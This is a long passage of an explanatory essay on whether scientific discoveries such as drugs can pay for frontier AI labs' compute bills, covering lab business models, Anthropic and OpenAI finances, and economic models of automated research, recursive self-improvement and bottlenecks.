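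The simplest way for an AI lab to get paid is to sell access to its model. Anthropic sells Claude Science, its product for researchers, through subscriptions and usage charges. The lab gets paid straight away, whether or not the research succeeds, and takes none of the risk of a clinical trial. But it earns no more from a great discovery than from a failed project that needed the same amount of work. A drugmaker that spent $1 million on AI to find the cancer drug in the example would owe the lab nothing more, however much the drug earned. Competition between labs also limits the price, since a drugmaker can switch to another company's model.

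A lab could ask for a share of the results instead. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and pricing based on outcomes would let the company share in the value created in fields such as drug discovery. She gave no percentages. Under OpenAI's ordinary terms, customers own what the model produces for them, so OpenAI would need a separate contract to get a share, most likely with a large company that wanted more than ordinary access.

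A 5% royalty on annual sales of $4.5 billion would bring in $225 million a year, but the payments would start about nine years after the lab found the molecule. Based on the Eli Lilly figures, a candidate entering preclinical work has about an 8% chance of reaching the market. Allowing for that risk, and for investors who want a 10% annual return, the royalty would be worth about $50 million on the day of the discovery. Most candidates would never come close to $4.5 billion in annual sales. A lab could still build a good business from hundreds of such agreements, but most of the money would arrive in the late 2030s and 2040s.

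Developing its own drugs would let a lab keep all of the discoverer's income, which is why Anthropic's purchase of Mithril matters commercially. The lab would also have to pay for the failures. The Eli Lilly success rates imply that a company spends about $650 million at 2010 costs, from preclinical work to launch, for each drug that reaches the market. That is a good investment if the drug earns $3.5 billion a year, but few drugs earn that much. The lab would also need people who know how to run trials, deal with regulators and manufacture medicines, which are not skills it gains by training AI models. On the usual schedule, Mithril's first drug would not earn anything until late 2036.

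Google's parent company, Alphabet, put its drug work in a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, which raises its own money and makes its own deals with drugmakers. Its early agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis, in 2024, show how the industry pays for discoveries it can't yet judge. Isomorphic received $82.5 million at the start, less than 3% of the possible total, and could earn up to about $2.9 billion more if its drugs reached agreed milestones. A separate company lets outside investors share the cost of failure, but Alphabet must also share the profits with them.

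A lab can combine these approaches, and one short of cash would probably start with access fees, because only they bring in money now.

### Selling to drugmakers while competing with them

A lab that both sells AI to drugmakers and develops drugs has a conflict of interest. To get good answers, customers have to tell the model which protein they are working on, which molecules they have tried and why those failed. Failed experiments are especially valuable because companies rarely publish them, and knowing about them could save a competitor years of wasted work. The lab also wants this kind of data for its own purposes, and drugmakers hold much of the human trial data that Teslo argues AI needs.

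A contract can forbid the lab to train models on a customer's data or show the data to its own drug developers, but it is hard to check that the lab obeys. In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery, for example, there was no evidence of wrongdoing, but outsiders had no independent way to determine whether the Copenhagen group's findings had reached the model. The dispute would have ended up in court if the discovery had been a drug worth billions.

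A lab could also give its own scientists a new model months before its customers, or refuse to sell them its best one. It could see from customers' usage which areas of research were becoming popular, without reading any confidential files. Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, runs Novartis, which competes with Anthropic's other pharmaceutical customers and could one day compete with Anthropic itself.

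Anthropic's choice of Mithril's rare muscle disease probably limits the conflict for now, because few large drugmakers work on it. The conflict would grow if Anthropic moved into cancer or Alzheimer's, where its customers expect to make much of their money. Drugmakers could respond by dividing their work among several AI suppliers, or by running openly available models on their own computers, where no AI lab can see the data. Either response would reduce a lab's income from selling access, so the lab has to expect its own drugs to earn more than it would lose in sales to drugmakers.

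## Can science pay for the largest training runs?

Revenue from scientific discoveries could cover only a modest part of what the leading labs have agreed to spend on compute. It may not need to cover more, because the model that designs proteins can also write software and draft contracts, and customers already pay billions of dollars for that other work. Science can therefore be worthwhile for a lab even if other revenue pays for its next training run.

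### What the labs earn and what they owe

Anthropic had to publish its finances before selling shares in November 2026. In the first half of the year it took in $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The breakdown of its compute bill below comes from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware had to estimate the middle two lines.

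| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion |
| Total | $8.95 billion |

Revenue was nearly seven times the cost of serving paying customers, so selling access to Claude is very profitable. Most of the compute goes into making the next models. The $5.93 billion also covers smaller experiments and the company's internal use of Claude, so it isn't the price of one training run.

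Anthropic's revenue rose another 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The much larger net losses in the headlines, such as $80.7 billion for the first half, come mostly from a non-cash accounting charge.

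Future bills are much bigger. Anthropic's first public filing, in October, left the total blank. MarketWatch added up the contracts to as much as $807 billion, but International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that this sum mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. On 2 November Anthropic gave the total as about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Nearly $450 billion of that falls due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), which is roughly $105 billion a year.

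Anthropic could avoid some of these bills if its sales disappointed. From early 2027, it can end a contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of that amount.

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale raised about $79 billion, and a private sale to six technology companies raised another $26 billion. Together these come to about $237 billion, so Anthropic needs about $213 billion more by the end of 2030, or $50 billion a year, not counting salaries and other costs. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so it might manage that even if it never sold a drug. But it would have to keep its customers, and Mowshowitz expects it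 to need even more compute than it has ordered.

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. In December, The Information reported that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even though it expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. The figures, relayed in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), came from unnamed people familiar with the company's finances.

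OpenAI's compute plans have also grown. In February 2026 it told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion. By July the reported figure was $750 billion by 2030 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and a presentation to investors that month put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The research firm Bernstein added up the contracts OpenAI has disclosed and reached only $614 billion by 2030, with a peak of $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Data centre delays could push some of that spending back.

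### How much could drug research contribute?

Anthropic told investors that knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, did work worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, and it gave a figure of $2 trillion for life sciences. Cabot Wealth describes the second figure as spending by pharmaceutical companies, though it is close to what the whole world spends on medicines. The figures show where Anthropic expects to find most of its customers, but they are not revenue forecasts. If Anthropic earned 1% of each amount, it would take in $400 billion a year from knowledge work and $20 billion from life sciences.

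The research budgets of drugmakers are a better measure of what they might pay an AI lab. Large drugmakers together spend roughly $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development (R&D). Suppose that one lab won a tenth of that, or $15 billion to $20 billion a year, and that its compute commitments were $807 billion spread over ten years, or about $80 billion a year. Drug research would then cover

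$15 billion / $80 billion ≈ 19%, up to $20 billion / $80 billion = 25%

of the compute bill. Against the $105 billion a year that Anthropic has to pay through 2030, the same revenue would cover only 14% to 19%. At OpenAI's projected peak, a single lab would spend about as much on compute in a year as all the large drugmakers spend on research.

A tenth is also a very generous assumption. Much of a drugmaker's research budget pays for trials, staff and materials, which an AI lab doesn't supply. According to Core Memory, Eli Lilly's chief executive agreed in January 2026 to commit $1 billion over five years to joint work with the chipmaker Nvidia, covering talent and infrastructure as well as compute. That is $200 million a year, or less than 2% of the roughly $11 billion that Lilly spent on research in 2024. If every large drugmaker spent 2% of its research budget on AI and gave all of it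 to one lab, the lab would receive $3 billion to $4 billion a year, about 4% to 5% of an $80 billion compute bill.

Selling molecules would not close the gap either. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that buyers often pay tens of millions of dollars up front for a preclinical drug. At $50 million each, a lab would have to sell 1,600 of them a year to raise $80 billion, and the price would probably collapse long before it sold that many. Buyers may pay hundreds of millions or even billions after a strong Phase II result, but someone has to fund the early trials first. Formation Bio develops drugs through trials, so it has an interest in arguing that most of the value comes from them, though the success rates in the Eli Lilly model suggest the same.

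A lab could also keep its drugs and sell them itself. The imaginary cancer drug in the previous section earned its discoverer $3.5 billion a year. To cover $80 billion, a lab would need about 23 such drugs on the market at once, and none would earn anything until years after the compute bills arrived.

### One model, many customers

Science doesn't have to cover the full cost of training, even though it does in these comparisons. The same general model can be used for chemistry and coding, so revenue from both can pay for it. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to the investment research site Sacra, so Anthropic did not have to train a second model for biologists. It sells Fable for demanding work of all kinds and restricts Mythos to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

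Revenue from science therefore needs to cover only the costs that science adds. These include extra training on scientific problems, safeguards against misuse, the inference that scientists use and any experiments the lab pays for. If scientists' fees exceed these costs, the lab gains from selling to them, however little of the training bill the fees cover.

The same reasoning applies when a lab decides how large its next model should be. Suppose that doubling a training run raises its cost from $10 billion to $20 billion. Coding and office customers would pay $8 billion more for the better model, after the cost of serving them, so doubling the run would lose $2 billion if they were the only customers. If scientific customers would pay another $3 billion, doubling it would make $1 billion. Science would bring in only about a quarter of the extra income, but the lab would not build the larger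 model without it.

Altman's argument for more compute could be right in this way even if cures never bring in much money. But if the other customers would pay $12 billion more, the lab would build the larger model with or without the cures. If they would pay only $1 billion more, scientific work would have to bring in the other $9 billion. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures that would let an outsider tell which case applies.

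Inference is different, because a chip working on a physics problem can't serve a programmer at the same time. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue. An unpaid research project that used $1 million of compute could cost Anthropic up to $7 million in lost sales, although fees to its sales partners would have taken some of that. A drugmaker that pays the normal price for inference causes no such loss. So a lab short of compute has a reason to sell to scientists before it pursues its own discoveries.

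The added cost of each discovery depends on the field. For a proof, nearly all of it is inference. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used about $1.3 million of inference at the price assumed earlier, and Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in half a year would pay for more than 4,500 attempts of that size. For a drug, most of the added cost comes from laboratories and trials. Developing a drug usually costs more than $2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Even if a lab spent $50 million of that on inference to find the molecule, free compute would make the drug only 2.5% cheaper. Better predictions would save much more, since a large part of the $2 billion pays for drugs that fail.

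Anthropic has started to pay some of these laboratory costs. Besides Mithril, it bought Coefficient Bio, a small New York startup, for $400 million, according to BioSpace's *Novartis CEO joins Anthropic board, embedding AI in the heart of biopharma*. newmoney's *Novartis* reports that Anthropic is also setting up its own laboratories. The $400 million would cover less than two days of Anthropic's average compute commitments through 2030.

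### The case for automating ordinary work

Altman thinks faster science may surpass every other effect of AI. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay from the research institute Epoch AI. They accept that an AI that automated all R&D and nothing else would be enormously valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they think the same AI would create more value by doing the work outside R&D.

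Erdil and Barnett start with American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Government statisticians attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to R&D by private companies. Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 points for publicly funded R&D, based on a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, which brings the total for R&D to 0.4 points, or about 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and the spread of techniques that other companies already used.

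They also argue that a company that can automate any job would have most of its potential customers outside research, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D.

Finally, they argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They looked at 14 tasks that a standard survey of American occupations lists for medical scientists, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. These included writing papers and grant applications, but not preparing tissue samples or directing studies. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. They argue that an AI that could do all 14 tasks could also do most office jobs, so companies would automate those jobs first.

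The task count is the weakest part of the case. Erdil and Barnett made the judgements themselves, and AI has since made progress on several tasks they thought reasoning alone could not handle. Claude has run protein-design projects for two days without help on any design decision, and robots can do some of the laboratory work. But an agent that can manage a two-day project in biology can probably manage one in accounting, which fits Erdil and Barnett's view that the same abilities will automate ordinary jobs.

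The labs' revenue so far supports Erdil and Barnett's argument. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. But Cabot Wealth read the customer case studies in Anthropic's prospectus and found impressive results in software, cybersecurity and life sciences, and weak ones elsewhere. If those results are typical, ordinary office work outside software is still an unproven market, and science may be one of the better prospects. Erdil and Barnett also have a stake in the question, because soon after the essay appeared they helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary jobs.

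#### Health and spillovers

One objection is that productivity statistics miss most of what a cure is worth. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, includes what patients and insurers pay for a drug but leaves out the value of the extra years of life. Murphy and Topel estimated that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 was worth $95 trillion, or more than $3 trillion a year. Research produced only part of that fall, but counting that part would add a great deal to the estimated contribution of R&D.

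Erdil and Barnett don't estimate the monetary value of better health. They expect medical progress to come mainly from automating other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments rely on. That is plausible for clinical trials, where recruiting patients and preparing documents cause much of the delay, but less convincing for Alzheimer's, where researchers still don't know which target to aim at. Either way, most of the value of better health doesn't help an AI lab pay for compute, because nobody pays the lab for it.

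A second objection is that R&D has large spillovers, meaning benefits to people other than those who paid for it, so low spending on research would not prove that research has low value. Erdil and Barnett reply that their estimates already count some spillovers. For the sake of argument, they then suppose that R&D causes all growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Using figures from Bloom and colleagues (2020), they find that 10% more R&D would eventually raise output by about 3%, while 10% more labour would raise it by about 6%.

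This reply settles less than it seems to, because 10% more labour means far more workers than 10% more R&D. Suppose a lab could supply AI workers equal to the entire research workforce. Spread across the whole economy, they would increase labour by about 5% and output by

1.05^0.6 − 1 ≈ 3%.

If they all went into research, they would double it, and output would eventually rise by

2^0.3 − 1 ≈ 23%.

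Erdil and Barnett think the true effect of R&D is smaller, about a fifth of the effect of labour. That makes the exponent 0.12 and the gain about 9%, which is still three times as much. The calculation overstates the case for research, because doubling research would also require twice the laboratories, and the gains would take years to arrive. Even so, the first AI workers might do more good in research than anywhere else, although most of the later ones would end up in ordinary jobs, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

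Companies have little reason to put AI workers into research on those grounds, because most of the 9% or 23% would go to other people. A government might have reason to do so. If AI workers do the most good in research but earn more elsewhere, there is a case for governments to buy compute for scientists, much as they pay for telescopes and colliders now. That case would not depend on a lab's promise to fund cures from its profits.

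Whether science can pay also depends on what counts as science. American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on all kinds of R&D, according to Epoch AI. A tenth of that, $100 billion, would nearly cover what Anthropic owes each year through 2030. But much of this R&D is software and electronics development, and Anthropic already sells coding tools to the people who do it. R&D in this broad sense may well pay for the largest training runs, with cures and new physics contributing little.

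### What else the promise does for a lab

Cures may still help a lab in ways other than sales, such as by attracting investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic looks forward to an "age of miracles" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much are betting on income that Anthropic doesn't yet have, and a small chance of curing cancer could be part of the bet. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic*, a hostile review, calls the prospectus the nearest thing to a "written creed" behind the industry's spending.

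We can't tell from the share sale how many buyers hold that belief. Isomorphic Labs, which investors can back only for its drugs, raised $5 billion in late 2026, while Anthropic raised about $107 billion from its share sale and the private sale together. The comparison is rough because Isomorphic doesn't train general models and needs less money, but it suggests that investors put most of their money into Anthropic for its business outside science. The six buyers in the private sale, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, didn't need to believe in cures to invest, because they all profit when AI labs buy compute.

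The promise may also attract staff, and it is personal for Amodei. His father died of a disease that later became curable, and Amodei spoke about this on the day the shares began trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), published before the share sale was expected, describes him as a teenager who cared about scientific truth and ignored the dot-com boom. Anthropic warned investors that it could lose employees who came to feel it was not living up to its values, but this warning was mainly about safety, so it is only indirect evidence that cures help with recruitment.

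Sincere motives could change how a lab spends its money. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. The founders could keep funding work on a rare muscle disease even if shareholders objected. But the company would have to pay for the compute first, so this freedom depends on its success in selling AI for coding and office work.

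Labs also need public goodwill, because they have to build data centres near people who may not want them. Opposition to data centres was a major issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Fears that the Democrats' victory would slow construction wiped about $2.5 trillion off US share prices in a day, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. OpenAI responded by promising to stop using secrecy agreements with public officials and to show residents its construction plans. These measures address how data centres are built, but not why. A cancer cure is a more attractive reason to build them than cheaper software, though it may not persuade residents who believe in the cure and still want the data centre built somewhere else.

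The race to automate AI research could matter more to a lab than any of this. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. A lab that believes this will treat a large training run as an investment in the next model, and will pay for it with coding revenue and investors' money whether or not its models lead to cures.

AI research may also be easier to automate than biology. Its experiments run on computers and need no regulator's approval, and the labs already have detailed records of how their own staff work. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing even a few saves a lot of money. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this would set off runaway progress, because AI research needs compute for experiments as well as ideas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but could not produce a paper their reviewers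 would accept. But a lab doesn't need runaway progress to profit from the investment, and may only need to improve its models slightly faster than its rivals.

Work on science can also serve this race. It can supply checkable problems for training, and the skills of planning experiments and judging evidence are useful in AI research too. When compute is scarce, though, searching for a drug takes compute away from the next model. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", Tom's Hardware reports, and has not disclosed how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

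## Would automated research make the whole economy grow faster?

If AI took over much of the world's research, the economy would probably grow faster for some years. Economists disagree about whether growth would then settle back or keep accelerating. It might keep accelerating through recursive self-improvement, because AI that improves AI also adds to the supply of researchers. But bottlenecks, the steps that limit the whole process however fast the others become, could prevent this.

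### How research effort becomes growth

Economists on both sides mostly use some version of an equation that Charles Jones of Stanford University published in the 1990s:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip or, for a whole economy, total factor productivity. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

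growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate each time technology doubles, so research effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in many industries. For example, doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. In the long run, 1% more effort raises technology by about r%. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times, or increased about a millionfold, while research effort rose 18-fold, so r for chips was nearly 5. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about 0.3.

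Suppose AI gave the whole economy 100 times as much research effort, with laboratories to match. Output would eventually be

100^0.3 ≈ 4

times as high. If that took 30 years, it would add almost five percentage points a year to growth, on top of the 2% or so that Americans are used to. Growth would then fall back as ideas became harder to find. Even without any self-improvement, then, automated research could produce a long boom.

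This estimate depends on reading the evidence the way Bloom and colleagues do. The forum post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that their data don't settle which growth model is right. When a product becomes too hard to improve, companies may replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. Ideas could then get harder to find for each product without getting harder to find in the economy as a whole.

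The estimate also assumes that the extra effort goes into equally ambitious research. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) show why it might not. In their model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps competitors, so each invention earns money for a shorter time. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies may turn to safer, smaller improvements. They cite a study by Hao and colleagues, which found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%.

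### When AI does the research on AI

Denser chips helped engineers design the next generation but didn't replace the engineers, so an r of nearly 5 never set off runaway growth in chips. AI research could be different, because a better model can do more of the research itself.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers a lab's computers could replace. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000 tokens, that output equals the work of 20 million researchers. The paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models.

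They then suppose that AI does all AI research, and that research effort rises in proportion to the quality of the software, A. Replacing E with a multiple of A in the equation gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at the same rate. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too few researchers to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth slows.

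Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three fields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their averages were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling would therefore take about 76% as long as the one before. AI software now takes about four and a half months to double in efficiency. Chan and colleagues calculate that, from this starting rate, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

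The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three fields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and two of them include values below 1. The true value may be lower than the central estimates because labs were rapidly adding compute during the period studied, and some improvements that look like better software worked only because of the extra compute. The true value may be higher because most estimates leave out improvements that labs make after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could make their estimates too high or too low.

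The calculation also cannot hold for long. If every doubling took 76% as long as the last, software would double infinitely many times within about 19 months, which is impossible. Difficulties would start earlier, because the ninth doubling would take about two weeks and a large training run can take three months or more. To keep up, labs would have to train models far more quickly, or keep improving a model they had already trained.

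The 22 signatories include a senior researcher at OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, and both companies benefit when people believe that AI is about to improve very quickly. But the paper uses the calculation to argue for closer government oversight of those companies. Other signatories, such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, are well known for warning about the dangers of AI.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

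In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that this doesn't follow. Even if AI did all AI research, progress could slow because ideas became harder to find or something else ran short. Progress could also speed up before AI did all the research. They therefore ask whether better AI makes AI research productive enough for progress to keep speeding up without more staff or compute.

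Their answer for now is no. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They estimate from past data that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research about 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. If all that gain came from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, each point raised productivity by about 9%, less than the 15% needed.

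The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the gain from each point seems to be rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains. The 15% threshold assumes that the return to research is 1. If it were 1.9, the top of the range reported by Chan and colleagues, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the loop would already be strong enough. This comparison is rough because the two papers define the return differently, but the result depends heavily on the return to research, which nobody has measured well.

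The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. In one experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to make the training of a small language model faster. They found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding improvements for longer. This was a single run of the agents on one task. Still, some kinds of improvement have an obvious limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

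### A cure doesn't supply more researchers

Recursive self-improvement can happen in AI research because an AI that finds a better way to train AI can lead to more or better AI researchers. A drug that cures Alzheimer's doesn't do this for medicine, since it raises A in the equation without raising E. Medicine would speed up as long as AI research kept supplying it with better and cheaper AI scientists, but medical discoveries would do little to speed up later ones.

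Cures could strengthen the feedback loop indirectly by earning money for AI companies. In a second model, Cunningham and colleagues include the income from better AI, which pays for more compute and data. The strengths of the different loops add up, and progress keeps accelerating if the total is above 1. They put the strength of the AI research loop at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.4. Drug revenue would contribute to this, but it is likely to cover only a small part of a lab's compute bill. A cure would also let some people work for longer, which would help the economy but would not make growth explosive.

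AI might also become much better at improving its own code without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely kind of acceleration in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. They expect mathematics and software to benefit long before fields with slow or messy results. OpenAI's proofs and the difficulties of drug development fit that pattern.

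In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited in the same paper, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percentage point a year.

### How one slow step limits the rest

Suppose that research needs two inputs, AI effort (X) and experiments (Z), which matter equally and both start at 1. A standard formula for research output, Y, is

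Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z)

With the number of experiments fixed at 1, doubling AI effort raises output by a third. Ten times the AI effort raises output to 1.82 times its starting level, and 100 times the effort raises it to 1.98 times. Output stays below double its starting level however much AI effort the lab adds.

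The result depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 100 times the AI effort | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, recursive self-improvement would soon stop, because research effort could at most double while ideas kept getting harder to find. An r above 1 causes acceleration only if research effort can keep growing with A.

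A bottleneck also changes what is worth buying. At the start, a 1% increase in experiments raises output by about 0.5%. Once AI is practically unlimited, the same increase raises output by about 1%, and more AI adds almost nothing. A lab would then gain far more from robots and laboratory space than from another data centre.

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so compute is the most likely bottleneck. A researcher on Google's Gemini models once guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times as fast, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's estimates of how well researchers can replace compute were inconclusive. The answer depends partly on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in the largest models. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments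 have to grow along with the models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an explosion.

### Weak links and fast automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to the whole economy in 2017. They found that automating research could in principle make growth explode, but that the tasks hardest to improve would limit growth. As Inference Magazine explains, people spend a smaller share of their money on things as they become cheaper. Farming has fallen from about 90% of the economy to less than 1%, so even a huge improvement in farming would barely raise total output.

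Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. The journal version of his essay *AI and Our Economic Future* notes that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that AI may eventually accelerate growth, but he thinks the large gains will come late because the vast majority of the weak links have to be eliminated first.

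Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, test the idea against American history. They find that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. At that pace, a machine that matches a worker today would be about twice as productive as the worker in 24 years. Automation accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to a summary of their work in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). If so, the economy has long been automating without growth accelerating.

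Their measurements are still changing. An earlier abstract, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap at five percentage points or more, which would double the machine's advantage in about 14 years instead of 24. They also can't directly observe which tasks machines took over. A key assumption in their January 2026 slides is that, on average, the next tasks to be automated are the ones with the highest labour costs.

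Their forecasts depend even more on how quickly automation proceeds. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites results from the paper in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, that 4% adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. But in the paper's fastest scenario, where computer-like progress spreads to every task, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30%. An economy growing at 13% a year doubles in less than six years, and one growing at 30% doubles in less than three.

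In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one research field helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this acceleration, provided that automation advances fast enough.

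The worked example shows how both sides can be right about bottlenecks. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI can multiply output by at most 1 divided by the share of the work that AI can't do. The limit is 2 if that share is a half, 10 if it is a tenth, and 100 if it is a hundredth. If the share halves every 35 years, the limit rises by 2% a year, which is similar to ordinary American growth. If it halves every three years, the limit rises by 26% a year. People freed from automated tasks can also move to the remaining ones, which raises the limit further.

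So the main disagreement is about how quickly AI will take over the remaining work, and history is a weak guide to that. Machines took generations to take over farm work, while Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research Claude does with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% to 26% within a few months of 2026. But Anthropic's work is mostly done on computers, and the rest of the economy includes nursing, construction and laboratory work. If robots learned those jobs quickly, the forecasts of Davidson and colleagues would look much more plausible, though researchers would still have to wait for clinical trial results.

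Robots could matter more for growth than automated research. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of producing goods, including more machines. Today, a factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output, because the workers can't run them all. If machines also did the workers' jobs, doubling the machines could double the output. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up growth further but might not cause the dramatic rise alone. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that most of the value of AI lies outside R&D.

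## Could narrower AI deliver the cures without superintelligence?

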